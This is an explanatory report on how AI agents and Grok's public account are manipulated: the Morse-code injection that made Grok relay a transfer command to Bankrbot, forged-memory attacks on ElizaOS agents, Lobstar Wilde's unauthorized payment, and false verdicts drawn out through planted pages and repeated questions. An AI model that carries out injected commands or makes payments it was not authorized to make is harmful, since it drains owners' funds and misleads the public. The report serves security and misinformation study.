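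A thief doesn't need the login to Grok's account, which xAI holds, to send Bankrbot a command from it. Grok writes posts at the request of strangers, so anyone who can get it to post a particular sentence can give Bankrbot a command in its name. Bankrbot can establish that the command came from Grok's account, but not who wanted it posted. This makes Grok a confused deputy, and Bankrbot a second one that acts on Grok's posts.

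### The theft of 4 May 2026

In the spring of 2026, Grok's account still had the wallet Bankr had created for it, which held billions of DRB. On 4 May, Bankrbot announced that it had sent 3 billion DRB to an address on the Base blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs how this happened.

The wallet contained a Bankr Club Membership NFT (non-fungible token), a one-off crypto asset that served as a membership card. Bankr gave wallets that held it wider powers to transfer funds. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), an article by the AI testing company Giskard, says that the NFT let Grok's wallet bypass the standard transfer limits.

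The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, apparently with some distracting formatting around it, and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply gave the English text, an instruction to send 3 billion DRB to a particular address, and tagged @bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a payment command from the account that controlled the wallet and made the transfer.

Nobody stole a private key or broke into Grok's X account. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, adds that the theft did not depend on a flaw in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

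The Morse code probably helped by hiding the command from any filter that examined users' posts. A filter might look for a wallet address next to the word "send", but it would have found only dots and dashes. People often ask chatbots to decode things, so the request was unremarkable. The command first appeared in readable form in Grok's reply.

BeInCrypto reports that the attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and that their X profile disappeared within minutes. Bankr's founder, Deployer, later said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. That 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000 by the published valuations.

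Some reports described the part the attacker kept as an informal bug bounty, a reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force disagreed and called it outright theft. It said the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details. Rivera Campos also says the money came back only after people had traced the attacker. Nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer the way a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, so an attacker who had hidden their identity better could probably have kept everything.

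Bankr had known about the danger for more than a year. It had blocked Grok in March 2025, and Deployer said that an earlier version of its agent contained a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one language model could not pass an injected command to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent and left the rule out, which was enough to make the wallet vulnerable again without any change in Grok's behaviour. Sending the new agent a test command from Grok's account would have revealed the omission before the attacker exploited it.

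After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block and pointed customers to optional settings, including one that stops Bankrbot from acting on an account's replies on X.

### Where the accounts conflict

The attacker's original post is gone and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its account does not settle whether the attacker put the tag for Bankrbot in the Morse code or asked for it openly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user allegedly asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. If so, the request openly named a payment bot, and xAI would have had a better chance of detecting it.

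The published accounts also disagree about the membership NFT and the value of the stolen tokens.

| Source | How the NFT got into the wallet | Value of the 3 billion DRB |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoSlate | The attacker found it there | $155,000 to $200,000 |
| BeInCrypto | The attacker gave it to Grok | About $174,000 |
| Rivera Campos | The attacker sent it | $150,000 to $174,000 |
| AI Incident Database | The attacker reportedly sent it | About $200,000 |
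| OECD | Not stated | $150,000 to $200,000 |

Most of these sources say the attacker supplied the NFT, but they aren't all independent. The AI Incident Database lists only two reports, one of which is Rivera Campos's article. CryptoSlate's version could also be partly compatible with the others, because an attacker might send an NFT to a wallet and later confirm that it was there. The blockchain should settle the matter, since it publicly records the sender and time of an NFT transfer.

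If the attacker did send the NFT, an outsider could increase the powers of someone else's wallet by sending it a gift. Something similar had happened in March 2025, when a member of Bankr's community sent Grok's wallet the tokens it needed to launch DRB. That gift was well-meant, but it showed that a wallet could be upgraded without its owner's agreement.

The disagreement about value matters less. The highest figure is a third above the lowest, and the price of a thinly traded token can easily move that much in a day. All of these figures are probably higher than what the attacker received, because selling 3 billion tokens at once pushes the price down.

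It is also unclear whether anyone had robbed the wallet before the 2026 theft. Peaster reported for Bankless that Grok sent away roughly 4 ETH in March 2025, which fits Deployer's explanation that the block was meant to protect Grok's future fees. ForkLog and Coinlive instead attributed the block to the 17 tokens that people had launched through Grok. The March 2025 reports therefore support at most one small transfer, not an earlier theft on the scale of the one in 2026.

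Bankr had another theft in May 2026 that is easy to confuse with this one. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that an attacker gained access to 14 wallets, and that Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse the owners. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who was affected, saw no evidence that anyone else had logged into the Bankr account and concluded that the attacker must have reached the keys some other way, according to an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC. If Allred is right, the attacker had the keys and did not need to trick a chatbot.

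### Whose fault it was

After the theft, Bankr emphasised Grok's part, saying that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". On this view, Bankrbot carried out an order from the account that controlled the wallet, as it would for any customer.

Grok did more than translate. Its reply included a working tag, which on X notifies the tagged account and, in Bankrbot's case, can start a transaction. Grok could have given the English text without one. Rivera Campos advises developers to treat any output of a translation or decoding step as a possible injection before they pass it to a program that can act. CryptoSlate includes a check on Grok's outgoing reply among the controls that would have changed the outcome.

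The case against Bankrbot is that Grok did what the user asked and translated the text correctly. CryptoSlate argues that a model can do ordinary work while the system around it gives its output too much authority. Bankr created the wallet and decided to accept a post from Grok's account as permission to spend. xAI can't know the command format of every bot that outsiders build around Grok's posts.

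Bankr also said that it did not hold the wallet's keys. This is true only in a narrow sense if, as BeInCrypto reports, Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. The attacker didn't need the keys, because Bankr's software could send funds from the wallet.

The term "prompt injection" describes Bankrbot's part in the theft better than Grok's, though it makes the theft sound mainly like Grok's failure. Grok complied with a request from the person who tagged it, whereas Bankrbot acted on the words of someone who had no right to use the wallet. Rivera Campos finds fault with both and blames the execution on "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system is given more power than is safe for its task.

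The theft would have failed if either bot had behaved differently, so the sequence of events alone can't settle who was at fault. What each company knew is more useful for judging that. Bankr had decided in 2025 that Grok could not be trusted with a wallet and had blocked it, but later removed the block by accident. Bankr could also prevent this kind of theft with one rule about one account, while xAI would have to recognise dangerous replies in many forms.

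Bankr therefore seems mostly at fault. But xAI could have stopped Grok from tagging a well-known payment bot, and the events of March 2025 had given it a public warning.

### Agents that read posts and hold a wallet

Bankrbot checks which account a command comes from, but some agents have paid strangers who just asked for money. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building AI agents that trade crypto and post on social media, in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025). At the time, bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. In these agents, the same language model reads incoming posts and decides when to use the wallet, so an attacker doesn't need a second bot to relay a command.

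The researchers connected an agent to an X account and to a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum where the currency has no value. They set the agent to post and respond to replies. One reply asked it to send 0.001 ETH to another account the writer claimed to own, and the agent sent it. When the researchers repeated the test on the main Ethereum network, the agent sent real money.

ElizaOS keeps private keys and passwords where the language model can't read them. That protected the keys, but the model could still call the plugin that used them.

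A fairly simple defence made the agent refuse the attacker's request. The researchers put markers around text from X and told the model to treat everything between them as untrusted data. However, none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked the attacker if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS stored conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one shared memory and gave parts of that memory to the model as context. The researchers think the record of a successful transfer made the attacker's request look normal.

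### False memories

Patlan and colleagues then showed that an attacker could write such a record. On Discord, a chat platform, they sent the agent a long message that ended with a harmless question about flowers. The middle of the message imitated the format of ElizaOS's records and contained an invented exchange with instructions about where to send money. The agent answered only the question, but it saved the whole message in its memory.

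Later, a different user asked the agent on X to make a transfer, and the agent sent the ETH to the attacker's address on the test network. The request was legitimate and nothing in the thread was suspicious, because the attack had taken place earlier on another platform. Checking the user's identity, as Bankrbot does, would not have helped, because the user was entitled to make the request.

An attacker who can write to the agent's database can give it instructions without sending it a message. The researchers inserted a false instruction into the memory of another ElizaOS agent and redirected a transfer on a test network. They consider this harder but feasible, because many such bots keep their memory in online storage.

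To compare defences, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks such as transfers, trades and votes. The main tests ran four models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 135 multi-step tasks with 564 malicious insertions. The researchers tried three system prompts, all of which marked retrieved text as data. The first was an ordinary prompt, the second warned the model about harmful instructions in retrieved material, and the third told it to get the user's confirmation before any payment.

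These measures worked well against instructions in outside data, especially with stronger models, and such attacks almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. False memories were much harder to stop and still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model tested. Even the requirement to get confirmation was unreliable, and some planted entries claimed that the user had already approved the action.

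In these tests, the researchers put the false memories directly into the material the model retrieved. The 55.1% is therefore the chance of success once an attacker has corrupted the memory, and doesn't reflect how hard that is to do.

Extra training was the most successful defence. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on thousands of examples, some of which contained false memories. The share of the 121 attacks that succeeded fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model became slightly better at its normal tasks. But the test used only single-step tasks, and its attacks were of the same general kind as those in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training might find an attack that still worked.

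All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The attack through Discord also relied on the agent being designed to let one stranger's messages influence what it does for another, and a better model wouldn't change that design.

### Lobstar Wilde

An agent can also give a fortune to a stranger who did not ask for one. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde its own X account and a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a memecoin named after the agent and arranged for the agent's wallet to receive the fees. They also gave the agent about 5% of the tokens.

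Soon afterwards, a user called treasure David told the agent that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (about $320) for treatment. The agent sent all its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52 million.

ForkLog valued the gift at about $250,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* put it at roughly $441,000. Pash estimated $450,000, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026). Whale Alert reported in *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000.

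There are two explanations for the mistake. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as intended, which suggests a misplaced decimal point or a confusion of units. This fits the numbers quite well, since a thousandth of the holding would have been worth between $250 and $450, close to the 4 SOL that the user wanted.

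The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) blames a crash instead. The crash erased the agent's knowledge of its existing balance but left it with access to the wallet, so it mistook everything it owned for tokens it had just bought. If so, the agent's memory was wrong, but its arithmetic may have been fine. A developer would fix a memory fault differently from an arithmetic error, and outsiders can't tell which one occurred without the agent's logs.

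The story about the uncle may have been a joke, but it persuaded the agent, Lobstar Wilde, to give something away. Manipulation can therefore explain a gift of about $320, and a malfunction explains the rest. Giving tokens to strangers was also normal for Lobstar Wilde, which later rewarded other users for completing tasks. In the Grok theft, by contrast, the attacker specified the amount and the address, and Bankrbot sent exactly that amount there.

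### Manipulation, malfunction and newer models

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt both incidents offline with simulated wallets. They classed the Lobstar Wilde transfer as an error with no attacker and recreated it as a payment in the wrong unit. Five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made neither mistake in the main tests, and one of OpenAI's models also avoided the Lobstar Wilde error in 60 further runs. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, made both mistakes. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make them.

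That is encouraging, but it is probably too confident a conclusion about the Grok theft, which involved products in everyday use in May 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how Bankrbot's agent worked, and Bankr built it to find payment commands in public posts and carry them out, so it may have been more likely to pay than a general-purpose model in a test. The tests were also small. When a model made no mistakes, the researchers could say only that its true error rate was probably below a limit of between 11% and 20%, depending on the number of runs. Even a low error rate matters, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If a crash caused Lobstar Wilde's error, a test with the wrong unit doesn't recreate it.

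Wang and colleagues also collected reports about AI agents of all kinds, and found that malfunctions caused most of the actual harm. Of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. But the catalogue includes many coding agents that deleted files by accident, and an agent that holds money and reads strangers' posts is a more attractive target. The full catalogue, which also covers researchers' demonstrations, has only ten incidents involving payments and trading. Untrusted instructions caused four of them, and a wrong recipient, amount or unit caused one.

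The owner of a wallet may care less about why a payment happened than about whether the agent had permission to make it. Hua and colleagues treat both the Grok theft and the Lobstar Wilde transfer as payments the agent was not authorized to make. They propose that companies deposit money as a guarantee that their agents will follow specific rules, such as a maximum payment. If an agent's records showed that it had broken a rule, the user would receive compensation without anyone having to work out whether or how a stranger had persuaded the agent.

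Somebody would still have to agree on the rule in advance. Pash could have set a limit for Lobstar Wilde, but nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so it is unclear who would have set a limit on it or who would have been entitled to the compensation.

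## Getting the account to confirm a false claim

An attacker trying to win an argument only needs Grok to post a reply that agrees with a false claim, which they can then present as independent confirmation. The reply doesn't have to contain a precise command, as it does when an attacker uses Grok to move money through Bankrbot.

An attacker can gain as much from getting Grok to deny a true claim as from getting it to confirm a false one. If Grok calls real footage of an attack old or fake, the people who posted it look like liars. Some of these disputes also have consequences away from X. In Hendrix's interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice said that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI supports some of the conspiracy theories behind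 it.

### Requests for a verdict

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) is the most recent large study of these requests. It used a 10% random sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day across X, not counting requests worded differently. Excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies left 29,294 queried posts and 30,390 answers from Grok.

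Grok's median delay was 59 seconds, less than half what Bobek and colleagues found in spring 2025. Community Notes were far slower and rarer. X displayed one on only 968 of the posts (3.3%), and the note appeared before the first request to Grok on only 55 of those. The median note arrived 7.3 hours after the first request.

X's rules also let Grok, but not Community Notes, publicly confirm a claim. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that queried posts were accurate, but X never shows such notes to ordinary readers. Someone who wants an official-looking "true" under a post on X therefore has to get it from Grok.

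Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Readers therefore usually can't tell from the reply whether it relies on a news agency or on a page someone posted the same day.

Grok doesn't simply agree with everyone. It judged 51.4% of posts true among those on which it gave a clear verdict. To check these verdicts, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the claims to a Perplexity model. Among the claims it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is some evidence that the verdicts are accurate, but two models that search the same web can make the same mistake. The researchers had no independent record of which posts were true, and they didn't observe whether users believed the answers.

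Many of the people asking may not have wanted an answer. An AI model classified 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question, and some users tagged Grok only to mock the original poster.

### A planted page about the Bondi Beach attack

The best-documented case of someone using a planted page to get a false verdict from a chatbot followed the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, had disarmed one of the gunmen. The same day, somebody registered a web address resembling a real Australian news outlet's and published an article crediting the disarming to "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional who does not exist. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the false name to this site.

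According to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), the article was on X by 9.46 p.m., less than three hours after the attack began. At 12.25 a.m. Grok told a user that Crabtree had "heroically disarmed a gunman". It gave several people the same answer over the next hour or so, then its answers began to waver, and eventually it called the story "AI-generated fake news". It was still occasionally repeating the false claim at 4 a.m.

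In the thread that Information Age examined, two users had taken offence at a viral post that praised al-Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it correctly answered Ahmed. It named Crabtree only after the other user gave it the contents of the fake article, and it added that he was in line for a medal. Other accounts tried the same thing with mixed success.

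Another user replied to a viral post with the false name and then asked, "@grok who's edward crabtree?" The name came from the hoax, so a search for it would mostly have turned up the hoax and posts repeating it, even though the question looks neutral. Searching for the real hero's name would have led Grok to the real reports.

This shows that planted text can produce a false verdict outside a laboratory, but whoever made the site may not have had Grok in mind. The registrant used a privacy service to hide their identity, and their motive is unknown. The users who fed the article to Grok clearly wanted a particular answer, but they may have believed the article themselves. Startup Daily's writer doubted that Grok's answers spread widely and thought that most people were using it to reinforce what they already believed.

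The same writer took about five minutes to set up a commercial chatbot to pick an event from the news, invent a contradictory version of it and generate a website with several articles supporting that version. The experiment tested only how easily someone could produce such a site, not whether Grok would accept it.

A planted source can also falsely use the name of a real publication. In a test for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never reported it, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did warn that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, and a short public reply would end before that point.

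### The Pravda network and data voids

The most debated large-scale attempt to plant sources is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*, which means flooding the web with false claims in the hope that they enter a model's training data or its search results.

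In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, that the prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that the company had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

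They ran their own test in April 2025, giving four chatbots, including Grok-2, the same 13 prompts repeatedly. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to back a false claim. Nearly all the citations came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as questions about biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than from prompts about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

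Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations come from *data voids*, subjects with so little reliable information that a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question. They also warn that exaggerating the network's influence helps the Kremlin, whose propagandists use such claims to justify their budgets.

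This is fairly good evidence that the network had not changed what chatbots generally said about Russia, but it is much less reassuring about an attacker who needs only one answer. Such an attacker can choose a subject that nobody else has covered, or invent one, as whoever wrote the Crabtree article did. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare describes this happening with stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Fringe outlets repeat a story's distinctive terms until anyone who searches for them finds mainly the story, so the attack combines a flood of articles with a lack of good ones.

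A chatbot can also help an attacker without endorsing the claim, because presenting it as disputed may be enough to cast doubt on an established fact. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting their claims presented those claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

### What the audits measured

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. For its June 2025 audit, *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), it collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots. Of these, 94 contained false information, 38 were non-responses and 198 debunked the claim.

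The false claim that the most chatbots repeated was about that month's war between Israel and Iran. Posts on X claimed that flight data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The screenshots actually showed a flight by Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 confirmed to NewsGuard that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. Yet Perplexity's public account cited "multiple credible reports" of the landing, and Grok's account wrote that it suggested "a secretive operation". Six of the 11 chatbots also confirmed the story when NewsGuard asked.

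Perplexity's answer was right that the reports existed, since The Telegraph in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had both carried the story. There is no sign that anyone planted it to fool a chatbot, so this looks like an ordinary error that a person using a search engine could easily have made. It still shows that Grok and Perplexity can agree and both be wrong.

Later audits in the series gave similar or worse results. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false ones almost half the time a year later, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found a rate of more than 28%.

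Chatbots did better in other tests. For NPR's experiment, NewsGuard asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, tested models with misleading claims about US elections and found that none affirmed them more than 4% of the time.

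| Test | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 5% supported the claim |
| Talbot and Olson | June 2025 | False claims in the news | 28.5% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | False claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
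| NPR | July 2026 | State-backed false narratives | About 25% failed to debunk it fully |
| ISD | Published September 2026 | Misleading claims about US elections | At most 4% affirmed the claim, for any model |

The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference in failure rates. NewsGuard picks falsehoods that are still circulating, which few good sources may contradict yet, while officials and journalists have been answering false claims about American elections for years. The studies also define failure differently. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, and a study by the company Forum AI counted any factual error. The Forum AI study found at least one error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots, including Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

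These percentages don't estimate how often Grok's public account is wrong, because the tests asked only about falsehoods and mostly used the companies' apps, without a thread of strangers' posts. But an attacker also picks the question, and would sensibly pick one that chatbots get wrong, so the audits that found the highest error rates are probably the better guide to this kind of attack.

### Leading questions

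Half the questions in NPR's test assumed that the false story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise, and Google's Gemini attributed it to a Russian disinformation campaign. Together with ISD's low figures, this suggests that a loaded question no longer reliably gets a chatbot to make a false statement about a well-reported event.

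The wording of a question can affect which sources a chatbot uses. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) describes an ISD test of more than 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. The four chatbots tested, including Grok, drew on Russian sources more often when the question was biased or malicious. A chatbot can cite a source without repeating a falsehood, but the citation still gives the person asking something to quote.

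Wording seems to matter more when the question is about a picture. In *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, an article by the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute explained that Grok guesses what an image shows based partly on the words of the question. The article gives the example of a video, probably AI-generated, of missiles raining down. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Phrasing can therefore change the answer in everyday use as well as in tests, even when nobody is trying to steer it.

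### Repeated questions and the first hours

Grok's answers to the same question can vary enough that an attacker may just need to ask again. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, measures this variation most clearly. It examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025, and looked closely at Grok's answers about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv.

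A video that supposedly showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport had more than 6.8 million views. The man who uploaded it insisted that it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. When he tagged the account himself, it called the footage "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking, and Grok answered 312 of their 353 requests. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its answers confirmed the claim. Sometimes it confirmed and denied the claim within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and described text that wasn't in the video.

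If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, the chance of at least one confirmation in *n* attempts would be:

1 − 0.69ⁿ

That works out to a 52% chance with two attempts and 84% with five. The real chances could differ, because Grok may see earlier answers in the thread and repeat them. Grok is also not always this erratic. In more than 170 answers that DFRLab examined, it consistently said it could not verify a viral claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their prompts to Grok-2, its answers differed only 3–4% of the time.

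DFRLab documented the contradictory answers but found no one who repeatedly asked in private and published only the answer they liked. That remains plausible and would be hard to detect. Asking twice can also help an honest user. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer if the user tells it to look at the evidence again.

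Timing affected the answers about the airport too. The Community Note was visible by 2.39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, although it still sometimes called the video real. At Bondi, the false name also did best in the hours before Grok absorbed the corrections. Both cases show that a false claim benefits from an early start, whether or not anyone plans it.

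*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that six AI writers run by X now dominate Community Notes, which Grok relies on for corrections. Human raters must still approve these notes, but when Grok cites one, it may be repeating what another AI system run by the same company wrote.

### Ordinary errors in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and X had record traffic in the following days. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* notes that X pays users for the views, likes and shares their posts get, which critics say encouraged people to post fake war footage. Those people had a financial reason to deceive readers but may not have cared how Grok assessed their videos.

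Some of Grok's worst mistakes were about genuine videos and photographs. A missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. When users asked about videos of the strike, Grok said they were from a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. It also said that photographs of the victims' freshly dug graves were from Jakarta.

It is unclear whether anyone induced the Peshawar answer. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that posts on X falsely claimed the Minab videos came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Grok may have picked up the idea from those posts, or the people who posted them may have got it from Grok. Grok could also have made the mistake by itself. In May 2025, DW's *Fact check* (2025) showed it an AI-generated picture of a burning aircraft hangar, and Grok matched the picture to real incidents in England, Colorado and Vietnam, though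 nothing in the prompt suggested those places.

The order of events would help to distinguish these explanations. If the false posts came first and xAI's logs recorded Grok retrieving them, they would probably be the source. Even then, it would be manipulation only if someone had written the posts for Grok to find or had steered Grok towards them, because a user who sincerely asks about a misleading post can get the same wrong answer as an attacker.

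### Fact-checkers and the midterms

Grok often gave people accurate corrections about the same war. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school in Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. ASL19 counted three replies mentioning Factnameh on 27 February and 147 the next day. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times in 17 languages. ASL19 describes Factnameh's website as its own, so it has an interest in this success, and it did not score each reply for accuracy. Still, the replies brought a specialist Persian-language organisation's work to people who would probably never have visited its site.

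This depends on Grok being able to read the fact-checks. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI services, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. If an organisation blocks crawlers, Grok may use a planted article instead of the organisation's fact-check.

Grok also gave a correct answer about a planted story in the US midterm elections. In late October 2026, posts on X claimed that four former employees had accused Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, of sexual assault. NewsGuard identified the story as a fabrication by the operation Storm-1516. When Unger asked Grok about the story in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies* (2026), Grok called it "a fabricated narrative" and also named Storm-1516.

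Unger complains that only people who already had doubts would ask Grok. Grok estimated that four accounts spreading the allegations had over 3 million views, while two posts debunking them had about 5,000. Those estimates may be wrong because they come from a chatbot, but slow or missing corrections were a wider problem before the election. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no Community Note on 93.1% of sampled posts spreading false claims about the midterms. Storm-1516 could reach millions of people on X without Grok's endorsement, and asking for it would have risked a public debunking under its own posts.

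## Whether reliance on a few accounts is a systemic risk

When Grok rejected the false story about Sherrod Brown, anyone else who asked about it could get the same correct answer. If Grok had confirmed the story, it might have misled them all. A *systemic risk* is a risk of harm that spreads because many parties depend on the same thing. The harm doesn't have to be unusually large. A hundred car crashes are a systemic failure only if they share a cause, such as a faulty batch of brakes.

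Public chatbot accounts are a plausible source of systemic risk because many people and programs rely on the same few accounts. X users ask Grok to check thousands of posts a day, and Bankr built a program that moved money on instructions from Grok's account. A fault in that account can therefore affect people who are otherwise unconnected.

### What monoculture does

Computer scientists call this kind of dependence a *monoculture*, after the practice of farming identical plants, which lets one disease destroy a whole field. Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance let a single flaw endanger most of the world's computers.

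*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) extended the idea to decisions. In its model, firms that all use the same algorithm to choose job applicants can make worse choices overall than firms that each use their own judgment, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm. The firms lose the benefit of making different mistakes, so this can happen without an attack on the algorithm. The result doesn't carry over exactly to readers of a thread, because they aren't competing to hire anyone. But people who check a claim separately can correct one another, and they are less likely to do so if they all accept Grok's answer.

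Asking a second chatbot helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Grok's and Perplexity's accounts both supported the false story about a Chinese cargo plane in Iran. But the two accounts disagree often enough on ordinary fact-checks that they are clearly not interchangeable.

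### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 parties each have a 1% chance of losing $100 in a given month because a chatbot fails. The expected total loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $1,000, whether they all use the same chatbot or each uses a different one.

If the failures are independent, about ten parties lose money in a typical month. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total tends to be from its average, is:

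$100 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $315

If everyone fails together, the total is either zero or $100,000, and the standard deviation is:

$100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $9,950

Real cases will usually be somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two parties' losses, the standard deviation is √(1 + 999ρ) times the figure for independent failures. A correlation of only 0.1 makes it about $3,160, ten times as high.

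Each party faces the same risk in every version of the example, but the differences between versions matter to whoever has to cover the total. An insurer with $2,000 in reserve could pay every claim in more than 99% of months if failures were independent. If everyone failed together, that reserve would cover 2% of the claims in a bad month.

A shared system can also go a long time without a failure that affects everyone. Grok has been answering mentions on X for 21 months. If such a failure had a 1% chance of happening each month, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 81%. Even at 5% a month, it would be 34%.

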